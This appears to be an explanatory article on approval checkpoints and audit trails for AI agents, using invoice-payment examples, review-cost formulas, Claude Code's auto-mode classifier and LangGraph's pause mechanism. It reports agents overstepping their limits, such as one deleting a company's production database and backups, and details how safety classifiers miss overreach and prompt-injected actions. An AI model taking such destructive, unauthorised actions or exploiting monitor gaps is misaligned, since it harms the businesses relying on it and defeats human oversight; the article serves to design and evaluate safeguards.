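# Human approval checkpoints and tamper-evident audit trails in deployed AI systems

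## What checkpoints and audit trails are

Human approval checkpoints and audit trails are two controls that organisations place around AI systems able to act on their behalf. At a checkpoint, the software holds a proposed action until a person approves, edits or rejects it. An audit trail is an ordered record of actions, decisions and approvals that people can use to reconstruct events later. Both are much older than AI, and any bank or accounts department relies on some version of them. They are now being applied to AI because companies let software built on language models pay invoices, write to customers and alter databases, tasks that used to go through an employee who could be held accountable.

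### Agents, tool calls and side effects

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using software tools, whereas a chatbot takes in text and returns text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

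To make a payment, the language model inside an agent writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the payment tool and gives details such as an account number and an amount. The model cannot move the money itself. Ordinary software around the model receives the call and either runs the tool or does not. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls this software the harness and describes the arrangement as follows: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." Checkpoints and audit trails are both part of the harness, so an organisation can inspect and change them without changing the model. The damage an agent can do also depends heavily on its permissions. Zhu and Cai observe that a weak model can have broad credentials, while a capable one may have no authority to act.

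Many tool calls change nothing. *How are AI agents used?*, a 2026 survey of 177,000 agent tools, sorts them by whether they permit perception, reasoning or action. Looking up a purchase order is perception, while sending money is an action with a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats agents as something to insure, uses a stricter test. An action counts only if it changes something external, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change on its own. Payments, emails, database writes and trades all qualify, but the model's internal reasoning does not. The paper proposes safe substitutes for such actions: saving the email as a draft, logging the proposed deletion without running it, and drafting the payment for approval.

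The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive. But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the specification treats these labels as advisory, so an organisation still has to find out for itself what each tool does.

An agent's errors differ from a chatbot's because the agent's actions have side effects. If a chatbot misreads an invoice for 4,900 euros as 9,400, its output is false, but an employee may notice before anyone pays. An agent that makes the same mistake pays 9,400 euros, and recovering the money then depends on the supplier or the bank. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose answers people take as fact, contrasts a wrong figure, which a right one can later contradict, with an executed action, which has already happened. *Cordon* (2026), a design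 for handling agents' actions as transactions, defines a side effect as committed when it becomes durable or externally visible. A payment waiting in a queue or an email in the drafts folder has not committed.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, says in the article that the agent did this with a single call to the cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task and says the results included a 30-hour outage and the loss of reservations and customer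 records.

Actions of this kind are a small share of what agents do. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. This estimate is limited because Claude did the classifying, the traffic came from one company, and almost half of it was software engineering. An agent whose whole job is to pay people will presumably have a much higher share.

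### Before the side effect and after it

A checkpoint pauses an action between the proposal and the commit. When a tool call matches a rule, such as "payments above a certain sum", the harness stores the task instead of running the call and shows the proposed action to a human reviewer. The harness then runs the call if the reviewer approves it, runs the edited version if the reviewer changes it, and runs nothing if the reviewer refuses. A checkpoint can therefore prevent a loss entirely, but only if the reviewer recognises the bad payment, and reviewers miss some.

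An audit trail does its work later. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an audit trail as a chronological record that allows people to reconstruct and examine the activities leading to an operation, from inception to result. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give a case. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. A day later the recipient complains that it contained confidential information. Now the company has to establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. In most deployed agent systems, Nian and colleagues argue, nobody could answer those questions with confidence. An answer is also worth little to an outsider if the company could have rewritten the record overnight, which is why the trail should be tamper-evident, meaning that later alteration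 or deletion of entries is detectable. (Vendors' word "immutable" usually means this, or storage that refuses changes.)

Accountants call these two kinds of control preventive and detective. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the audit agency of the US Congress reissued in 2025 for federal managers, define a preventive control as one meant to avoid an unwanted event and a detective control as one meant to discover and correct it. They tell managers to consider preventive controls first because these are generally more cost-efficient, and add that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how quickly the correction follows. By that standard, an audit trail is not a detective control until someone uses it to find problems, for example by checking last month's payments for duplicates or by looking into a supplier's complaint. It does, however, cover the many actions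 that no checkpoint stopped. It also records the approvals themselves, and without those entries a company could not show afterwards that a person had agreed to anything.

Both mechanisms are easy to confuse with monitoring, which means watching a running system, often with other software, for signs of trouble such as a jump in spending. Monitoring may raise an alarm in time to stop an action, but most actions go ahead without anyone approving them, and a monitoring dashboard need not preserve evidence that would satisfy an auditor.

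Testing before release estimates how an agent will behave on cases that somebody thought to try. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that this is not enough, because agents can work out their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and because thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most deployers can afford. Even a very good test result describes only the agent's general tendencies, while the reviewer at a checkpoint has to judge a specific action, such as one payment to one account.

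### Separation of duties and the flight recorder

The approval checkpoint descends from separation of duties, the rule that no one person should handle a transaction from start to finish. GAO asks managers to have different people authorize a transaction, hold the assets and account for them. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook*, written for local governments, gives the example of a bank deposit. The employee who handles the cash cannot adjust the ledger or move funds between accounts, and the employees who do those jobs have no access to customers' payments. Banks apply the same rule when one employee enters a transfer and a second must confirm it, which they call maker-checker or "four eyes". Theft then requires two people, and a typing error goes through only if both miss it. GAO acknowledges that two people can still collude.

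The military version of separating duties is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, compares failing to separate duties to handing one person the keys, the lock and the code, according to the accounting firm Plante Moran's *What's at stake when organizations lack proper segregation of duties* (2019).

Organisations that accept the rule do not always enforce it in their software. Auditors for the Texas Comptroller searched the state's payment system for transactions that one person had been able to process alone, and found 667, worth about 150 million dollars, from 23 agencies and institutions. In each, the same person had entered or altered the payment and then approved it. This does not prove that any of the payments were fraudulent.

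An agent can create the same gap in one step. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to a company's email, purchasing, ledger and bank can create a supplier, approve that supplier's invoice and release the money, all under one identity. A checkpoint puts a second party back into the transaction. Using another AI model as the second party is less effective than it looks. Zhu and Cai note that models which share training data, prompts and sources tend to share errors, and that a critic reading the same misleading material as the agent is not an external verifier.

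Outside accounting, the audit trail's nearest ancestor is the flight recorder. It runs on every flight, because nobody knows beforehand which one investigators will need to reconstruct, and engineers build it to survive a crash, though it does nothing to prevent one. Unlike a flight recorder, which has to withstand fire and impact, an audit trail has to withstand tampering by people, some of whom may have good reason to want an entry removed.

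### Three positions a person can hold

A person's role in an AI system is usually called "human in the loop", but the phrase is too broad. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to several separate traditions. The human's role was to prevent unintended harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in the debate on autonomous weapons, and to supply training feedback in machine learning. A supplier who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these roles.

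A useful way to distinguish kinds of human oversight is to ask what happens to an agent's payment when the person is away. If the person must approve each action, the payment waits. If the person watches the agent and can interrupt it, the payment goes out, because the agent proceeds unless someone stops it. If the person reviews the record afterwards, the payment goes out whether or not they are there. Only the person who approves each action is at a checkpoint. The person watching has to notice a problem in time, and at PocketOS there were only nine seconds and, by the founder's account, a single destructive call to interrupt. The person reviewing the record afterwards depends entirely on the audit trail.

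People tend to shift from approving each action to watching as the system works. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise, and holds that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving everything. That position is reasonable for programming, where a developer can often revert a bad change, but less so for bank transfers, which are harder to reverse.

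The same study estimates that 73% of tool calls have a human in the loop "in some way". That figure is of little use to an assessor because it does not distinguish calls that a person had to approve from calls that a person could have stopped.

### One invoice from arrival to payment

Suppose a company's agent pays 2,000 supplier invoices a month. Most are for less than 1,000 euros, but about 20 exceed 50,000 euros, and together those total more than a million. The agent can read the invoice mailbox, look up purchase orders and delivery records, write to the ledger and call the bank's payment service. The company starts with one rule: the software holds any payment above 50,000 euros until someone in the finance department approves it. The department therefore gets about one approval request per working day.

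An invoice for 62,000 euros arrives from a machinery supplier.

| Step | Side effect | Does it stop? | What goes into the audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the invoice | None | No | Time, sender, a copy of the invoice, the figures the agent extracted |
| It compares the invoice with the purchase order and delivery record | None | No | Which documents it consulted, and the result |
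| It enters the invoice in the ledger | The ledger changes; an accountant can reverse the entry | No | The values written |
| It calls the payment tool | None yet | Yes, at the checkpoint | The proposed payee, account and amount, and the rule that applied |
| The reviewer approves | None | The hold ends | Who decided, when, and what the screen showed |
| The software runs the payment | 62,000 euros leave the account | No | The bank's reference and the amount paid |
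| The agent emails the supplier | A message goes out | No | The recipient and the text |

While the payment awaits approval, the reviewer can still prevent any loss. For example, the bank account on the invoice might differ from the one the company used last time. The reviewer then refuses the payment and calls the supplier on a number already on file, and the audit trail records both the proposed payment and the refusal.

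An invoice for 640 euros goes through the same steps, except that it isn't held for approval. The agent calls the payment tool, and the software runs the call and sends the money before anyone in the finance department knows about the invoice. If it was a duplicate, the company will find out only when someone searches the audit trail or the supplier reports it, and will then have to ask for the money back.

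## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

The company in the invoice example set its approval threshold at 50,000 euros, so the machinery supplier's invoice was held for review and the 640-euro one went through. Another company might have chosen 5,000 euros, or held payments of any size to a new bank account. A deployer can write these criteria as fixed rules, which the harness applies to every tool call in the same way, or have another language model classify each call. In both cases, the aim is to reserve the reviewer's limited attention for the actions most likely to do serious harm.

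### Fixed criteria

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible actions such as making payments, behaviour outside the agent's usual pattern, and anything above a limit that users set. The cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) want approval "where the cost of error is high". Their examples, as quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, are system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records.

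Software cannot test whether an action is "high-stakes", so a deployer has to define the term as conditions on the tool call. Six criteria cover most cases.

| Criterion | Can usually run without approval | Should usually stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Entering an invoice in the ledger | Deleting a supplier's records and their backups |
| Size of the possible loss | Reordering stationery | Signing a one-year supply contract |
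| People or systems affected | Correcting one supplier's address | Changing payment terms for all suppliers |
| Sensitivity of the data | Reading a public price list | Opening payroll files |
| Recipient | A note to a colleague in the finance department | A customer list sent to an outside address |
| Amount of money | 640 euros to a known supplier | 62,000 euros to anyone |

Reversibility is hard to judge because it depends on what happens after the action. IMDA points out that a change may become difficult to reverse once it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. Reversibility is also not enough on its own to decide which actions need approval, because a rule that stopped every irreversible action would stop a five-euro payment as well as an 80,000-euro one.

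Before Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, let an agent handle its internal IT tickets, it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to IMDA, about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30%, such as corrections to the chart of accounts, wait for an engineer's approval. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. IMDA gives no error figures for the scheme. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, which is debatable. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor reads before an engineer notices.

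Payment rules often have several thresholds. The invoice company could allow payments up to 50,000 euros without approval, require one approver up to 250,000 and require two above that. It also needs a limit on the running total, because an agent that repeats a 900-euro mistake 200 times has paid out 180,000 euros without reaching any threshold. Finally, it needs a default for actions the rules do not cover. IMDA recommends refusing the action when no reviewer is reachable or when the agent attempts something no approval policy covers.

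### When a review is worth its cost

Expected value gives a first answer to where a threshold should lie. A review pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the proposed action is harmful, d is the reviewer's catch rate, L is the loss that stopping the action would avert, and c is the cost of the review, including the delay.

Suppose that one in a thousand of the company's invoices is harmful (p = 0.1%), that the reviewer catches half of those (d = 0.5), and that a review costs 3 euros (c = 3). For a 500-euro invoice, the expected saving from a review is 0.001 × 0.5 × 500, or 0.25 euros. That is less than the review costs, so the invoice goes through without one. For an 80,000-euro invoice, the expected saving is 40 euros, so the invoice is held for review. The break-even amount is c divided by p × d, or 6,000 euros.

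Unusual features should have their own rules because they change p, the chance of harm. If an invoice names a bank account that the company has never paid before, p might be 5% instead of 0.1%. Reviewing a 500-euro invoice is then worth 12.50 euros, so it should also stop for approval. Reversibility affects L, the size of the loss. A duplicate payment to an honest supplier takes some staff time and a refund request to fix, while a payment to a fraudster may lose the whole amount.

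The formula also helps decide when to add a second approver. If the second person catches half of what the first missed, the combined catch rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the extra review pays for itself above 12,000 euros. But a second approver who sees a colleague's signature may look less closely. If that person catches only a tenth of what the first missed, the break-even point rises to 60,000 euros.

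None of these inputs is easy to measure. A company can estimate p from the errors it has found in past payments, but that leaves out the errors nobody found. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the true break-even for a single approver could be 600 or 60,000 euros.

A more serious fault is that the formula treats each invoice separately, although the same reviewer handles them all. Under the formula, the company should lower its threshold from 50,000 euros to 6,000. Suppose this adds 200 invoices of about 8,000 euros each to the 20 large ones, which average 80,000. Each added review is worth 4 euros and costs 3, so the company expects to gain 200 euros a month. But the reviewer now receives 220 requests instead of 20, nearly all of them harmless. If the extra requests reduce the catch rate from 0.5 to 0.35 for all invoices, including the large ones, the checkpoint's monthly benefit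 after review costs falls from 740 euros to 460.

A better test for adding a request is therefore

p × d × L > c + k × S

where k is the fall in the catch rate that one more request causes, and S is the expected loss, p × L, added up over all the invoices under review. In the example k is 0.15 divided by 200, or 0.00075, and S is 3,200 euros. Each added request thus has a hidden cost of 2.40 euros, which turns an apparent gain of 1 euro into a loss of 1.40.

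The drop to 0.35 is an assumption, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a decline of this kind among 1,053 paid testers as they answered more prompts. The article also suggests that what a company asks people to approve matters. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. People evidently read the plans, though some of those rejections surely express a preference for another approach and have nothing to do with danger. One request about a plan also takes less attention than thirty about its steps.

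### How auto mode sorts actions

A rule can check the amount on an invoice, but most of a programming agent's actions have no comparable number to check. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and destroy a week's work in another. In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a language model takes over most of the approval decisions in Claude Code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval requests and that some switched the requests off altogether. Anthropic's internal incident log included an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user had allowed. The designers of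 auto mode also considered honest mistakes, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads) and a model that pursues goals of its own.

Auto mode has three tiers:

1. The software lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, along with narrow types of command that the user has approved in advance. It suspends advance approvals so broad that they would cover almost any command.
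2. It lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo such edits with version control.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a separate language model that decides whether to block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project.

So fixed rules based on reversibility still settle most actions, and the classifier handles the remainder.

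The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no with a single token, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter and so avoid the slower second stage.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent's arguments cannot lead the classifier to a wrong decision, and it removes the tool output because hostile text usually arrives there. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and output made the classifier worse at detecting overreach. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

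A classifier that can't read tool output may be unable to tell whose job an agent is cancelling if the agent identifies the job only by number. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models under a common procedure. When the request clearly stated which jobs the agent could cancel, the models still missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations. They missed 4% when they could also read the tool output.

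Anthropic gives the classifier more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and bypassing other people's review. Under the instructions, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation because the job may belong to someone else.

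When Claude Code blocks an action in auto mode, the agent normally receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Claude Code stops and asks the user only after 3 consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session. The user therefore sees repeated blocks, but a single dangerous proposal may be blocked without anyone reviewing it.

### What the March 2026 error rates support

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which the agent overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

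| | Harmless actions blocked, real traffic | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

This pattern arises because the second stage examines only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release those actions but cannot catch any that the filter missed. It cuts false alarms from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

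The 0.4% figure is fairly precise for that traffic because the sample is large. The 17% figure corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% is not a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs. These results show that auto mode catches most overreaching actions but misses a substantial minority, though the sample of 52 is too small to tell whether the miss rate is nearer one in ten or one in four, to compare kinds of action, or to detect a modest improvement between versions.

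The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. If a classifier also tends to miss the actions that people miss, its true miss rate is higher than the rate measured on these cases. The sample also can't be used to estimate how often an agent overreaches, which is p in the review formula.

The two rates together still show how triage could help a reviewer. Suppose they applied to 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. The classifier would block about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. A person reviewing every blocked action would get about 48 requests instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be harmful instead of one in a thousand. At that rate, even a 500-euro payment would be worth reviewing. The other two or so harmful actions would go ahead without review.

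Anthropic judges the 17% by comparing auto mode with what it replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement for users who had turned off all approvals, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. Anthropic warns the latter group not to substitute it for careful review where a mistake could damage critical systems. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommended running it in isolated environments.

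### What later versions changed

Auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and newer versions extend this to every plan. The classifier now runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has added prohibitions that a user's request cannot lift, above all on sending secrets outside. The software also checks whether code is about to go to a public repository and whether a command would discard uncommitted work. The limits of 3 and 20 blocks remain, and Anthropic's documentation says users cannot change them. When a run reached the limit with no user to ask, Claude Code originally shut the process down, but now it refuses the action and the agent keeps working.

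Some of these changes followed a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the part of the test that used attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence of progress against deliberate attacks, but the 7% does not replace the 17%, which was the miss rate for real overreach by an agent trying to help. The August article gives no new result for the 52 cases.

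Independent tests have been less favourable. Yang and colleagues gave three programming agents 128 maintenance tasks with instructions that deliberately left the limits unclear. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without mentioning that some belonged to a colleague. Claude Code's classifier, already running on Sonnet 5, let through 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. The equivalent checkers let through 93% of forbidden actions in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code.

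These results do not refute Anthropic's, because the classifier often lacked the information it needed. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools returned. When Yang and colleagues wrote the limits into the request, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell to 8%, and its rate of wrongful blocks fell to 2%, from 42% in a repeat of the original test. The added limits were complete because the researchers took them from the answer key, whereas a company's own rules are rarely complete. Still, the gain is large enough to suggest that writing down what the agent may touch helps a deployer more than waiting for a better classifier.

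*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several approval systems on 682 programming tasks. Without any approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The share was 15.0% with a rule-based checker that passed unclear cases to a model and 14.8% with Anthropic's auto mode, which was not a measurable difference. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models, so they tested its design more than Anthropic's product. Their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and examines what it changed, reduced the share to 6.7%. A company cannot test a bank transfer this way, because it cannot roll back the transfer once the money has left.

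### Fixed rules compared with classifiers

Fixed rules are more predictable than a classifier. The harness will stop a 62,000-euro payment every time, even after a model update, but a classifier can decide differently about the same action. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 forbidden actions through Claude Code's classifier three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Changing the model can have larger effects. When they replaced the classifier's model with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, it refused to process any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so misses almost disappeared, but the number of permitted actions blocked in a separate set of 224 rose from 23 to 134.

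Instructions in a conversation are also less dependable than rules. A user can tell Claude Code not to deploy anything before a review, and the classifier will then block deployments. But Anthropic warns that this limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, and advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

A fixed rule is also easier to audit, because it is a line of text and anyone can check whether a given payment met its condition. Auto mode gives less explanation. When it blocks an action, the recorded reason in most sessions is the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and users can look up that rule's wording. However, an auditor investigating a loss usually wants to know why the software allowed an action. In the two-stage design, the fast filter produces only a single yes-or-no token for an action it clears,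 so there is no reasoning to look up.

Fixed approval rules become less effective over time because the people who work under them add exceptions. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything, and the share of users with such exceptions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule can also miss an action that is worded differently from the pattern the rule matches.

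A classifier handles new wording better, but it needs maintenance. By default, auto mode treats only the current project folder and its connected repositories as trusted. A company has to describe its other trusted systems in ordinary prose, or the classifier will keep blocking routine work. The company also has to monitor who edits the configuration. According to Anthropic, a developer's personal exception can override some of the organisation's blocking rules, and a company can accidentally discard the built-in rules when it writes its own list.

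IMDA recommends fixed safeguards for higher-risk actions and models for risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content. Claude Code can combine the two. It applies the user's rules before it consults the classifier, and a rule that requires a person's approval triggers a prompt even in auto mode. The invoice company could do the same by keeping its 50,000-euro rule, forbidding the agent to change supplier records, and using a classifier to flag unusual smaller payments. If the classifier fails to respond, the payment should wait. Claude Code similarly refuses an action when it gets no verdict.

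### Relaxing approval as reliability is shown

A company that starts with strict rules will want to loosen them once the agent has worked well for a while. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, advises starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. Dayos plans to reconsider whether to keep some tickets away from its agent once safeguards have worked in practice.

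The amount of good behaviour the company needs to see depends on the error rate it wants to rule out. A common rule of thumb is that if n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that fewer than one payment in a thousand is harmful, the company would need 3,000 payments without a harmful one. Since its reviewer catches only half of the harmful payments, it would need 6,000 approvals in which the reviewer finds no harmful payment, which would take 25 years at 20 large invoices a month.

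Finding no harmful payments in the first year would show very little. Even if the agent made them five times as often as the company assumed, the reviewer would have about a 55% chance of finding none among the year's 240 large invoices. Small invoices provide evidence much faster because there are nearly 2,000 a month, and the company can check them afterwards against bank statements and suppliers' complaints. But a good record on 500-euro invoices from regular suppliers is weak evidence about a 90,000-euro invoice from a new one. The company should therefore relax its rules separately for each kind of payment, beginning with those that are frequent, small and easy to recover.

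A high approval rate is a poor substitute for this evidence. A reviewer who approves 97% of requests may be overseeing a reliable agent, or may have stopped reading the requests. IMDA treats a low rate of human overrides as a possible sign of rubber-stamping.

A new model, a new tool or a change in the agent's instructions can alter the agent's error rate and make the existing evidence out of date, so the company should restore the earlier threshold after any such change until it has fresh results. It can also keep sending a random sample of the exempt payments to the reviewer. Sampling one in 50 would add about 40 requests a month, and a harmful payment in the sample would be a reason to restore the earlier threshold.

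## Pausing an action, taking the decision and resuming

The machinery supplier's 62,000-euro invoice is above the company's threshold, so the payment has to wait for someone in the finance department to review it. The wait may last ten minutes or a weekend. In the meantime, the server may restart, the supplier may send a corrected invoice, or a colleague may pay the bill by hand. The harness has to store the half-finished task, find it again when the answer arrives, and make exactly the payment that the reviewer saw.

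### The life of one request

When the agent proposes the payment, software outside the model compares the tool call with the approval rules before anything runs. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a client library that wraps each tool and sends every call first to a policy service, which returns ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on server clusters, puts the check in a single gateway between the agents and all their tools.

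The check has to cover the details of a call as well as the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program run, and switches the program off if the number is zero. Payments of 640 euros and 62,000 euros likewise go through the same tool.

The policy service returns REQUIRE_APPROVAL for this invoice. Before showing the request to a reviewer, the harness saves the task's state, including what the agent has read, the steps it has finished and the call it proposes. After the reviewer answers, the harness loads the saved state, carries out the decision and records the outcome in the audit trail.

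LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, does this with a function called `interrupt`. A LangGraph program consists of steps, and a developer can call `interrupt` inside any of them. In simplified form, the payment step looks like this:

```
def payment_step(task):
    call = task.proposed_call        # payee, account, amount, invoice number
    answer = interrupt(call)         # the task stops here until someone answers
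    if answer.choice == "reject":
        return "refused"
    if answer.choice == "edit":
        call = answer.edited_call
    return bank.pay(call)

# later, when the reviewer has answered:
resume(task_id, answer)
```

According to LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, `interrupt` stops the step by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. The framework catches the exception, saves the task's state, hands the proposed call to the surrounding application and waits indefinitely. When the application restarts the task with the reviewer's answer, `interrupt` returns that answer and the step continues. The application must supply the same task identifier as before, because a new one starts an empty task. (LangGraph's documentation calls the saved state a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with a person's approval.)

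When the pause signal is an exception, error-handling code can catch it by mistake. Programmers often wrap unreliable code in a handler that catches every error so that the program can continue. If such a handler surrounds `interrupt`, it also catches the pause, and the task doesn't stop for the reviewer. Depending on the rest of the code, the program may then make the payment without approval.

LangGraph can check the reviewer's answer against a declared format, but if the developer declares none, it accepts any value. In Python, any non-empty text counts as true, so a step that tests only whether the answer is true would treat the word "no" as an approval.

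Edits need more careful handling than the short example shows. Correcting a mistyped amount is a proper use of the checkpoint, but a reviewer who changes the bank account and releases the money in the same click has created and approved a payment alone, which separation of duties should prevent. The harness can avoid this by sending an edited call through the approval rules again and requiring a different reviewer if the payee or account has changed.

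Amazon's Bedrock Agents leaves more of this work to the deployer. AWS describes two built-in patterns. With user confirmation, the agent pauses before calling a function and sends the function's name and values to the deployer's application, which asks the user to approve or reject the call. With return of control, the application receives the function call and can check, change or reject it. The deployer has to build the approval screen in both cases. AWS considers these patterns better suited to interactive use, where the person using the application is also the approver. If a separate reviewer may not answer until the next day, AWS suggests Step Functions, its workflow service, which can hold a task until a reply arrives. LangGraph, by contrast, uses `interrupt` for both short and long waits. An assessor of a Bedrock deployment would therefore find much of the checkpoint in the deployer's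 own application code.

### Faults during the wait

If the saved state exists only in the server's working memory, a restart on Friday night erases it, and the reviewer's approval on Monday has no task to resume. No money moves by mistake, but the invoice stays unpaid. Someone may start the whole task again, repeating steps that had already changed the ledger. LangChain addresses this with durable storage, such as a database. Machine Learning Mastery's tutorial *Building a ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Approval Gate for Autonomous Agents* uses LangGraph's in-memory store instead. That is adequate for its demonstration, which only prints text, but a company that copied the code into production would lose every pending request at each restart.

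The next fault is peculiar to how LangGraph resumes. It doesn't continue from the line where the task stopped. It runs the whole step again from the beginning, and only the call to `interrupt` behaves differently the second time. Suppose a developer had put the ledger entry into the payment step:

```
ledger.add(invoice)          # runs before the pause, and again on resuming
answer = interrupt(call)
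bank.pay(call)
```

The company would now have the invoice in its ledger twice, and every further pause in the same step would add another copy. It could prevent this by moving the ledger entry to a separate step or to a point after the approval. It could also make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. For example, the step could set the entry for invoice 4471 to 62,000 euros instead of adding a new entry for that amount each time.

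A side effect can still run twice even if it is placed after the pause. If the server fails after the bank has sent the money but before LangGraph has recorded the step as finished, a retry will call the bank again. The harness should attach a unique reference to each payment, and the bank's service, or a table the company keeps, should reject a second payment with the same reference.

Running a step again can also attach an answer to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches answers to the pauses in a step purely by their order. For example, a step might ask the reviewer whether to accept a supplier's new bank account and then whether to pay. The reviewer says yes to the account. Before the task resumes, a colleague adds that account to the supplier file, so the code skips the first question on the second run. The payment question now comes first and receives the stored yes, so the payment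 goes out without anyone having approved it. LangChain tells developers to keep the order of pauses the same on every run and never to skip one conditionally. Giving each approval its own step is simpler.

LangGraph's pause has no time limit, but a company will probably add one, because suppliers expect to be paid, and must then decide what happens when it expires. Approving the payment automatically keeps work moving, but a fraudulent invoice sent while the finance department is on holiday could then be paid without review. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a paused agent resumes only after explicit approval "or automatic approval, if configured". If a company applied such a setting to unanswered requests, its checkpoint would only delay actions that nobody had approved.

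Refusal by default is the safer rule. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a control system for agents in which an unanswered request counts as refused after a fixed time. The system attributes that refusal to no individual, so nobody appears to have decided on a request they never saw. Refusing by default does cause late fees and annoy suppliers. A reminder before the deadline, or a deputy who receives the request when the first reviewer is away, limits these problems.

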